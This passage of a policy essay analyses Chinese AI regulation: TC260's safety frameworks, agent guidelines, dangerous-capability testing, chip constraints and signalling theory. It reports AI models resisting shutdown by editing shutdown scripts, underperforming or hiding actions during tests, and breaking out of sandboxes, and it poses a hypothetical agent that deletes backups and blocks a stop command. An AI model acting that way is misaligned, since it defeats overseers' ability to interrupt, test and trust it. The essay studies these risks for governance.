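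These duties are hard to explain as a demand for obedience to the Party. An app that always praised the Party would still break Article 8 if it persuaded a teenager to give up her friends. The same article also bans political content, including subversion and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. But most of the new duties protect users from the company. Their weakness is that they rely on the company to notice users' dependence, when it may earn more from users who stay online.

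Article 24 comes closer to control of the system itself. A company that discovers a major safety risk in its service must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. This works as long as the company can switch the service off, as it can with a companion app running on its own servers.

### The first two safety frameworks

Official Chinese documents also discuss the possibility that people might be unable to switch off an AI system, mostly in the safety frameworks that TC260 has published every September since 2024.

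TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), published on 9 September, was the first of China's safety frameworks to describe an explicit scenario of losing control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times. In it, a future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. TC260 wrote only that such a future could not be ruled out.

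Version 2.0, from September 2025, described a quicker route to the same outcome, in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it starts to gather resources. It also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its governance principles. This gave loss of control more weight than listing it as a risk scenario, because a principle is meant to guide all the measures a framework recommends.

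Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. China Daily reported that Wang thought the core objective had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang's employer had published its own framework for catastrophic AI risks two months earlier, so it had an interest in presenting the official version as a turning point. But the CAC chose to publish the commentary, and Reuters found another expert interpretation on the same website that raised the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

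### The agent guidelines of May 2026

By the spring of 2026 the question had become practical, because Chinese companies were selling AI agents in large numbers. The official guidelines, in Sinocism's bilingual text, define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Xinhua reported a survey in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026.

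On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first systematic Chinese policy to treat agents as a subject of their own, after years of regulation focused on generated content, model filing and data. Under the opinions, Reuters reports, developers should be able to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The opinions also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with poisoned data and software flaws.

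The Implementation Opinions promote agents at least as much as they restrain them. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official presented the Opinions as a way to carry out the national "AI+" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. The official also wanted safety and controllability built into agents throughout research, deployment and marketing. Two weeks earlier, the government had blocked a foreign takeover of the Chinese agent company Manus. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, China Policy interprets that decision as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive.

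The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is also the ordinary word for a car skidding off the road. The CAC's official who listed "behavioural loss of control" next to privacy leaks and unauthorised actions was probably thinking of an office agent that deletes the wrong files, rather than one that seizes power. In November 2026, Xinhua listed it among the risks holding back large-scale use of agents. A factory manager will not hand over the production schedule to software that may ignore instructions. Control of this kind helps growth, so an official can support it without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

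### Xi Jinping on human control

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

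This is clearer than *anquan kekong* alone because it specifies that humans must be in control, but it leaves open which humans. A system that obeyed only the Party's leaders would be under human control, and so would one that obeyed only its owner. Xi also made this point second, after calling for open source and innovation-driven growth, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop both fast and steadily.

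*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces the emergency language to a Politburo study session in April 2025, where Xi asked for the same systems of monitoring, warning and response. Two months earlier, the government's new National Emergency Response Plan had listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Officials had thus begun to treat AI as a possible source of national emergencies more than a year before the Shanghai speech.

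### Framework 3.0: from scenario to reported behaviour

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 organised research institutes and companies to write it under the CAC's guidance. The CAC, which decides which political answers are acceptable, therefore also supervised China's most detailed official account of AI escaping control.

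The preface includes a promise to seek answers to Xi's four questions, and the principle on loss of control repeats almost word for word his demand that AI always remain under human control. Xi's speech had no legal force of its own, but it shaped a technical document within two months.

The main advance over version 2.0 is that the framework describes behaviour that researchers and companies have already reported. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour gives these cases:

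- Some models, after receiving an instruction to shut down, edited or disabled the shutdown script and went on with their task.
- Some recognised that they were being tested, and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a better assessment.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real outside systems in order to raise their test scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and the validity of safety tests. Invalid tests are a problem for any regulator that relies on testing before release, because if a model can detect when officials are questioning it, good answers are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The framework does not name the models in these cases. British researchers had observed something similar in a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around the UK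 AI Security Institute's isolated test environment in August.

The preface also warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. TC260 asks for vigilance over whether the pace and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control. The framework also calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks, and it includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents and a set of guidelines for the research and development of models. As written, its advice therefore covers laboratories that the Interim Measures exempt because they don't offer their models to the public.

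In the same paragraph that mentions catastrophic risks, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing safety risks the starting point and goal of governance. These aims are usually compatible, but they could conflict if a company found, a week before launch, that its new model hides some of its abilities during tests. Putting innovation first suggests that the company should release the model with extra monitoring, but it would probably have to wait if it followed the principle of keeping AI "always" under human control.

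The framework's first principle partly resolves this by recommending tolerance and room for error in general, but prompt action against risks to the public's rights, national security or human survival. A company would still have to decide whether a model that hides its abilities poses such a risk.

### Which texts bind companies

| Text | Date | What it asks companies to control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
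| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Mainly content | Binding |
| Rules on human-like AI | In force July 2026 | Effects on users, and content | Binding, with fines |
| AI ethics review measures (trial) | Spring 2026 | Research and products that pose ethical risks | Require a review |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | The behaviour of agents | Advisory |
| Xi's Shanghai speech | July 2026 | AI in general | Political direction |
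| Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | All of these, including loss of control | Advisory |

The agent guidelines are non-binding opinions, so Reuters overstates them when it writes that they "require" developers to be able to block improper behaviour. Non-binding advice can still matter a great deal in China. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), confirmed that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, but expected it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing products. A company that ignored the framework might find its next filing harder, though it could ignore the parts that officials never ask about.

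### Must a Party that wants obedient AI also fear losing control of it?

An outsider might infer from the censorship rules that the Party must be especially worried about uncontrollable AI. The inference has four steps:

1. The Party wants AI to do what the Party wants.
2. An AI system that nobody can direct or stop will not reliably do what the Party wants.
3. The Party's leaders think that such systems are possible, including in China.
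4. Therefore they fear such systems and will accept real costs to prevent them.

The content rules are good evidence that the Party wants AI to obey it. Every government and company also has reason to worry about AI it cannot direct, since almost by definition nobody can rely on such a system. The Party may have a further reason to worry, because it does not tolerate organisations that could rival it, and an AI that gathered money, computers and followers would be one.

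The official texts now support the claim that leaders consider such systems possible, but it is less clear whose systems worry them. A day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. If he fears attacks that use American AI, he may want China to build powerful models faster. The framework describes runaway models more generally, in terms that would also apply to Chinese ones.

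The argument is weakest in its last step. Leaders who want obedience have a reason to fear uncontrollable AI, but people often don't fear things they have reason to fear. Even leaders who do fear it may judge the danger remote, or think that others should make the sacrifices needed to prevent it. Chinese state media, for example, dismissed an American company's call for slower development as a Cold War tactic.

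#### Filtered speech and uncontrolled actions

A developer can control what a model says without being able to control what it does. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its servers and tells it to free up storage. The agent refuses every question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, as it was trained to. It then deletes the company's only backups and blocks the command to stop, because stopping would leave the task unfinished. The keyword list would not have caught the problem, because the agent's text contains no forbidden words, and neither would the bank of political questions, because the agent refuses those questions as trained.

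A model can also be under human control without being obedient to the Party. If it has no access to other systems and runs on a computer that its operator can unplug, it is easy to control in the sense that matters for accidents, but the Party would still ban it from public use if it criticised Xi freely.

The censorship rules are poor evidence that Party leaders worry about runaway AI, since the Party would want those rules even if runaway AI were impossible. Leaders may still be worried about it. But the rules could make officials overconfident. An official who sees a model refuse forbidden questions 97% of the time may conclude that the company has the model under control.

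Some of the existing procedures could nevertheless serve both purposes. Companies already submit models before launch, name a responsible person, keep logs and wait for approval. Zhang and colleagues argue that the numerical pass marks in the 2025 standard show regulators are willing to set measurable requirements, and that the existing assessments could expand to cover more severe dangers. Officials would need new tests and people able to run them, but not a new kind of legal authority over companies.

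#### Trust in the state's own projects

The Party may also worry mainly about AI that others control. Public chatbots belong to companies the Party does not fully trust, and millions of people use them. A military laboratory or a police contractor works under officials the Party appoints and can remove. Leaders could believe that loyal people will keep a system under the Party's control, and so demand less proof of safety from the state's own projects.

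That belief would be mistaken about the failures in Framework 3.0. A model that disables its shutdown script does so whether the military or a business operates it. A military model could also do far more damage, and a leader worried about coups has reason to watch military AI especially closely. At the United Nations in September 2026, China's deputy representative Sun Lei urged governments to treat military AI cautiously, but his concern was miscalculation and an arms race, not that the AI might escape control.

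The published rules fit this explanation only partly. The Interim Measures exempt research that provides no service to the public, whether the laboratory is state-owned or private, so they don't suggest that the state particularly distrusts private research. Rules for military AI may exist in secret, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence of what leaders think.

#### Confidence that people can govern AI

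A simpler explanation is that Chinese leaders take the risk seriously but expect to manage it. Calling for "controllable" AI presupposes that control is possible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable, in contrast with an American debate about threats to humanity.

Beijing's agent policy of October 2026 fits this description. The city plans to explore supervising agents by type and risk level, and to open test ranges where companies can stage attacks on their systems. Lin Jianhua, a senior planning official, told reporters that the city would also support models that learn while in use and "evolve" by themselves, to keep raising the upper limit of intelligence, Xinhua reported. A month earlier, TC260 had warned about AI that improves itself. Local officials compete for investment and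 do not speak for the national leadership, but a leadership that greatly feared self-improving AI would probably have discouraged them from supporting it.

So the original inference goes too far. A Party that wants obedient AI has good reason to worry about uncontrollable AI, and since 2024 its institutions have described that worry in growing detail. This doesn't show that leaders would give up much growth to reduce the danger, and a costly, binding requirement would be better evidence that they would.

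### No binding test for dangerous capabilities

As of early December 2026, no published Chinese rule requires a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Such a test would check, for example, whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a power company's network or copy itself to another computer. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the existing rules and concluded that they mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. In June 2026 they recommended that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk. Framework 3.0 and the agent guidelines do not require them.

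Several binding procedures come close. Officials test public chatbots before launch with questions mainly about content, though some of the unpublished ones may concern weapons or hacking. The assessment for companion apps covers emotional harm, training data and child protection.

The ethics measures, which ten ministries issued in spring 2026, reach further into research. They require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work. According to Latham & Watkins, some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an outside expert review. Han Kun says the measures turn abstract principles into a procedural requirement that officials can check. An ethics committee could refuse to approve a model until someone had tested its hacking abilities, but that would be up to the committee. Neither law firm describes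 a fixed test or a level of ability at which a company must stop.

Other work on dangerous capabilities is voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update added a pledge to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks but has not published the results. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Chinese companies and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models.

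The most detailed Chinese template for a binding rule is the framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for AI models' abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and escape from control. A model that approached a yellow line would need stronger safeguards and more oversight before work continued. Crossing a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents much easier to acquire, could stop further development or release. The state could turn this into law by requiring companies to run the framework's tests and act on the results. A California law in force since January 2026 takes a step in this direction by requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

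China would also have to decide which models to test. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and only the strongest few would need demanding tests. The current duty to file depends on whether a service can influence the public, so it doesn't identify those few. A regulator could start from Framework 3.0's proposal to grade risks partly by how intelligent a system is. If companies adopt the self-evolving models that Beijing wants to support, a single test before launch will not be enough, because a month later the model may have abilities that nobody tested.

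## Have the rules held back Chinese AI development?

The rules have delayed some Chinese chatbots and pushed some companies out of the consumer market, but there is little sign that they have held back the models themselves by much. In the year and a half after the generative AI rules took effect, Chinese companies closed most of the gap with their American rivals. They have since fallen somewhat further behind, and a shortage of chips and money explains this better than regulation does. Exactly how much the rules have slowed development is unknown, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

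### Four periods of tightening and loosening

The Carnegie Endowment divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods and attributes the shifts to the state of the economy and how China's leaders rate Chinese AI against American AI. When leaders think China is strong on both counts, they tighten control over technology companies because they believe the country can withstand it. When they think China is weak, they loosen control to help the companies grow.

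| Period | Economy | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Behind, but able to catch up | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the United States in key areas, or ahead | Crackdown on technology firms; first binding AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Softer rules on generative AI |
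| Since early 2025 | Still weak | Close to the best in the world, after DeepSeek | More controls, but also a push to spread AI |

In 2017, during the first period, Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, up from 11% a year earlier. By the second period, Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and strict rules seemed unlikely to do much harm. ChatGPT's release ended that confidence in a year when the economy was already struggling, and the CAC softened its generative AI rules the following summer.

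The balance between agencies changed too. Sheehan told the newsletter aiproem in *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (2026) that the top leadership decided in 2023 or 2024 that the CAC had too much influence over AI policy and asked the National Development and Reform Commission to coordinate it. Sheehan heard this privately, but the commission's signature on the 2023 rules is consistent with it. According to Carnegie, new regulations also had to be checked for their effect on the economy and business confidence.

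Carnegie's explanation fits the first three periods well, but three cases are few, and the timing of the deepfake rules fits badly. The CAC completed those strict rules in November 2022, near the end of a very poor year for the economy. Officials may just have been finishing a draft they had published in January. Still, the case suggests that a weak economy doesn't lead officials to loosen the rules until leaders also believe China is falling behind.

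The fourth period is a better test of which factor matters more, because Chinese AI now looks strong and the economy doesn't. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports an official count of around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, which suggests that confidence in the technology has mattered more than the economy. A simpler explanation is that regulators have more to deal with because so many people now use generative AI. Zheng Ning, a law professor quoted in the article, explains the new rules in roughly this way. By June 2026, more than 700 million people in China used generative AI, 98 million more than six months earlier.

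### What AI+ and the Five-Year Plan pay for

While regulators were adding rules, the government was pressing the whole economy to use more AI. The AI+ initiative aims to spread it through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In 2025 Carnegie called AI+ a "policy meme", meaning a slogan that shows officials and companies what the leadership wants and that they can invoke to raise money. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, responded with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about US$14 billion) by 2027. The initiative has since added a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027.

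That target measures how widely people use AI, and a country could meet it with models well short of the best. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. Chan says they want AI as a general-purpose technology that makes many industries more productive, and that they care most about cheap models, wide adoption and machines that work in the physical world.

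The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, supports this reading. According to Chan, one of its major priorities is "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. Embodied AI is also a key target for a new US$138 billion state venture capital fund. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially those on chips. Sheehan adds that the plan promotes lifelong education, partly in response to job losses from AI.

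Chan describes where policymakers put most of their effort, and they could still be interested in AGI. The Politburo called for attention to AGI in April 2023, DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building it, and Beijing's city government wants to support models that improve themselves. A chip programme serves either purpose, since the factories that supply chips for warehouse robots could also supply them for training a very large model. The state can therefore pay for much of what AGI would require without making it an official goal.

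Concern about jobs may limit the push for adoption. In early 2024 Sheehan asked a group of Chinese policy specialists to rank seven risks from AI, and they put the effect on jobs sixth. A year later some of them were worried about it. Labour mediation bodies have since declared that replacing a worker with AI is not a legitimate reason for dismissal, and major state media repeated this. A company that has to keep its accountants saves less by buying software that does their work. If officials enforce the position widely, it could slow AI+ more than any chatbot filing, although Sheehan thinks it may be only "a little bit of friction".

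### Sheehan's case that China regulated heavily and still caught up

President Donald Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing AI models because he feared it would endanger America's lead over China, though he later signed a milder version. In June 2026, after the cancellation, Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and had largely caught up with the United States in that time. When the generative AI rules took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. By early 2025, DeepSeek's models were good enough to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares.

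Sheehan thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and does not think regulation caused the recovery. He says China had plenty of talent and several companies large enough to use it. It also helped that the CAC wrote narrow rules quickly, left the details to technical standards that companies helped write, and learned from each round. Sheehan says its officials had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, but that years of meetings with companies have made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

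This is strong evidence against the claim that a country with heavy AI regulation cannot compete. It is much weaker evidence of how much, if at all, the rules delayed Chinese companies. Without the rules, they might have caught up in early 2024 instead of early 2025, or they might have caught up at the same time. Both possibilities fit the record equally well.

Catching up is also easier than leading. Chinese developers could study American products and, in some cases, train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. American companies have accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Chan regards the distillation campaigns as serious but thinks they explain only part of the progress, because Chinese researchers have also published real innovations. Still, copying lets a follower make up a few months lost to paperwork. The same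 rules might hold China back more if its companies ever moved ahead, because they would have nobody to copy.

The quality of Chinese models is a poor measure of the harm these rules do. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that involves no service to the mainland public, and companies need approval only when they want to launch. The rules should therefore do little damage to research. The harm should appear instead in the products that ordinary people use and in the finances of the companies that sell them.

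### Delays, compliance and who pays for them

According to Sheehan, some companies waited several months for approval, and others read the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial uses of AI, which rarely need a filing.

A delay of a few months matters in a market where products age quickly. If a chatbot stays competitive for nine months and approval takes three, the company loses a third of the time it had to sell the product. Its researchers can work on the next model while they wait, so the delay reduces revenue before it affects capability. Capability suffers later if the company has less money for chips and fewer user conversations to learn from.

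Small companies probably suffer most, because the required data checks, keyword lists and test questions are the same whatever a company's size. Alibaba can assign a department to this work, but a start-up with 30 employees might need several of its staff for it. If they would otherwise have been improving the model, losing that work hurts the company more than paying their salaries.

Companies could avoid the wait by selling to other businesses or launching abroad, as Bit Wise suggested, and many did well overseas. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Chan mentions that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. But Chinese companies had other reasons to look abroad, including customers who wanted cheap models, so their success there doesn't show how many went there to avoid the filing.

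The state's information controls also help Chinese companies at home. Because the authorities keep major Western competitors out, Baidu and ByteDance never had to compete with ChatGPT for ordinary Chinese users. Carnegie makes this point about the years before 2020, and it applies at least as well to chatbots. A Chinese company may lose three months to the filing and still be better off than in an open market. Consumers have more reason to complain, since they have to wait for domestic products and cannot easily use foreign ones.

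The market has 700 million users, so the rules have clearly not stifled it. They may still have changed what it offers, because a company that expects trouble over open-ended conversation has a reason to build a tool for summarising meetings instead. There is no published figure for how many products companies abandoned before filing.

#### Wider controls on money and people

The state influences both capital and talent, which Sheehan treats as separate from policy. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 frightened investors. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly 50% in the year to early 2025, and Carnegie lists regulatory scrutiny among the reasons, along with slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty. After DeepSeek's success, officials in its home province reportedly began to screen its potential investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly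 had to hand in their passports.

The state has not replaced the missing investors with unlimited money of its own, though many Americans assume it has. Sheehan told aiproem that Chinese AI companies are short of cash. One company told Sheehan that entrepreneurs are afraid to accept government funds because they could be jailed if the business fails. The strongest companies may now find money more easily. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) mentions a report that DeepSeek raised US$15 billion in October 2026 from Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

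These controls on investors and employees are not part of the rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. It is quite possible that the filing system did little harm while the state's broader treatment of technology companies cost China a good deal of investment. Sheehan's argument is convincing about the filing system but less so about the broader treatment.

### Chips as a rival explanation

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind America's. Sheehan thought in June that over the previous year American companies had regained some of their advantage. Both put this down largely to computing power and capital.

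American technology companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba planned to invest a little over US$53 billion in AI over three years, or about US$18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about US$80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend a combined US$650 billion in 2026. Since October 2022, American export controls have also kept the best AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, out of China. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, but Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's. Chinese factories also struggle to produce advanced chips in large numbers.

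Manufacturing is China's main bottleneck in the near term, according to Chan. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, so they use older ones that print the finest patterns in several passes. As a result, more chips are faulty and each working chip costs more. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking many of them into one system. These systems perform well but use power less efficiently than comparable American ones. China has enough electricity to tolerate this, having added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. But Huawei still needs enough chips to link together, and American companies are already installing hundreds of thousands of AI chips in their data centres.

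The state is trying to get more out of the chips it has. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) reported in February that Beijing was exploring a state-run national cloud to pool computing capacity and allocate it more efficiently. Companies have responded with designs that let large models run on less computing power. Many Chinese models use an architecture called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text.

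Timing is the best evidence that chips matter more than the rules. Chinese models caught up in 2023 and 2024, when officials were inexperienced and approvals took months, and slipped back after the filing procedure had improved. If the procedure were the main obstacle, the reverse should have happened. The chip controls fit this timing better. According to Carnegie, they had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls. By 2025 the shortage was serious enough that it may have delayed DeepSeek's next model.

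The comparison isn't perfect, since China was also adding AI rules while its models slipped back. But the new rules on labels and companion apps barely affect how well a laboratory can train a model, while a laboratory without enough chips can't train it at all.

### Does China want AI to develop more slowly?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that leading laboratories must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The heads of OpenAI and xAI expressed support. Based on the filing rules alone, one might expect the Chinese government to welcome such a call.

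The Chinese response was hostile. An editorial in the state-backed tabloid *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

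Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), a long follow-up article, accused the American companies of trying to protect their market. It noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around US$2 trillion, was buying computing power on a huge scale and had not slowed its own work. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued in the article that safety tests and outside audits would favour established companies, which can absorb the cost, over newcomers. That is a fair point about regulation in general, including China's own filing procedure.

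This episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's essay called for tighter American controls on chip sales to China as well as a slowdown. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly. Even a government that badly wanted a slower pace would have objected to that. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked in the ABC News report what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. The Global Times editorial also acknowledged the danger, arguing that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

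A proposal that treated both countries equally would have been a better test. Meanwhile, China's own plans suggest that it wants to move quickly. It aims to reach its 70% adoption target by 2027, and TC260's latest safety framework calls innovation the first priority. When the American model Mythos proved unusually good at finding software flaws, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, concluded that China needed its own equivalent.

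China's leaders have been more willing to discuss AI safety than the pace of development. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, the two agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI. None of these proposals or agreements would require a laboratory in either country to delay training its next model.

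### Keeping the best models at home

In 2026 the Chinese government also began to consider restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss such limits, including on unreleased models. Officials also talked about making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The report relied on three unnamed people, who said the scope was still undecided.

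On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a more formal proposal. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in China's data laws, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", the next category. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

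The draft is narrower than the July talks suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through APIs. A bank in Brazil could keep querying a model hosted in China, but the developer might need permission before the bank could run that model on its own machines. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could release their models openly and license them abroad.

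Hsu (2026) argues in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that China's open release of its models was always going to be temporary. So far the evidence is mixed. In the spring of 2026, Sheehan thought Alibaba was keeping some of its best models closed because it was spending so much on them and needed to earn money, not because policy had changed. The October draft does show a change of policy, but the first two companies known to have registered under the new system received permission.

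The commercial effect could still be considerable, because the draft does not restrict the kind of access that many foreign customers trust least. Sheehan doubts that American companies would have adopted Qwen if they had needed to sign a contract with Alibaba and believed that their data might go back to China. They could use Qwen because they could download it. A slow export registration would also delay developers who went abroad to avoid the wait at home.

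## How much can regulations reveal about what the state wants?

Regulations reveal a good deal about how the Party-state ranks its aims for public AI services. They reveal much less about its view of powerful AI in general, and almost nothing about its military projects. A rule is good evidence of a priority if it requires the state to give up something it values, officials enforce it, and a state with other aims would have been less likely to adopt it.

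The last condition matters most. Almost any government would ban AI-generated images of child abuse, so such a ban reveals little about what sets one government apart, however much that government spends on enforcement. Requiring a chatbot company to keep a list of forbidden political keywords reveals more, because far fewer governments would do it.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists and political scientists have long studied how to judge intentions from words and actions. In *Robert Jervis*, Snyder credits Jervis, a political scientist, with an influential distinction from 1970. A government can send some signals easily, for instance by giving a reassuring speech. Other behaviour, which Jervis called "indices", requires too much sacrifice or is too much a part of the government's character to fake.

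In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a cost makes a signal informative. An employer can't see how productive applicants are, but can see their education. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and raise their pay by only 1, so they don't get it. It costs a more productive worker 0.75 for the same raise, so they do, and the employer can tell the two apart.

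If education were an equal sacrifice for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Even a large sacrifice is therefore informative only if its size differs between the types that the observer wants to distinguish. Holding back a chatbot for several months is a small sacrifice for a government that worries mainly about dissent, but a large one for a government that puts growth above everything. Chinese officials accepted such delays, which counts against the idea that growth overrides all else. This holds even if they did not mean to send a message, just as Spence's applicants can study without thinking of it as signalling.

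Talk is "cheap" when it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the company learns nothing from her claim that she is able. Many real cases fall between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that, under certain assumptions, talk conveys more when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer.

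Xi Jinping's call to keep AI under human control is cheap talk in this sense. Foreign governments can still learn something from it, because they and China would both suffer if people lost control of AI. They learn less if Xi would have made the same speech simply to win looser export controls.

Leaders can also make their signals costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that would anger their public if they broke it, or they can sink costs by taking on an expense up front, as when they mobilise troops. In a brief on AI, CSET counts licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs. That only partly fits the Chinese registry, because companies bear most of the expense. The state gives up officials' time and some growth, though the lost growth seems to have been modest.

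### Four explanations and what each predicts

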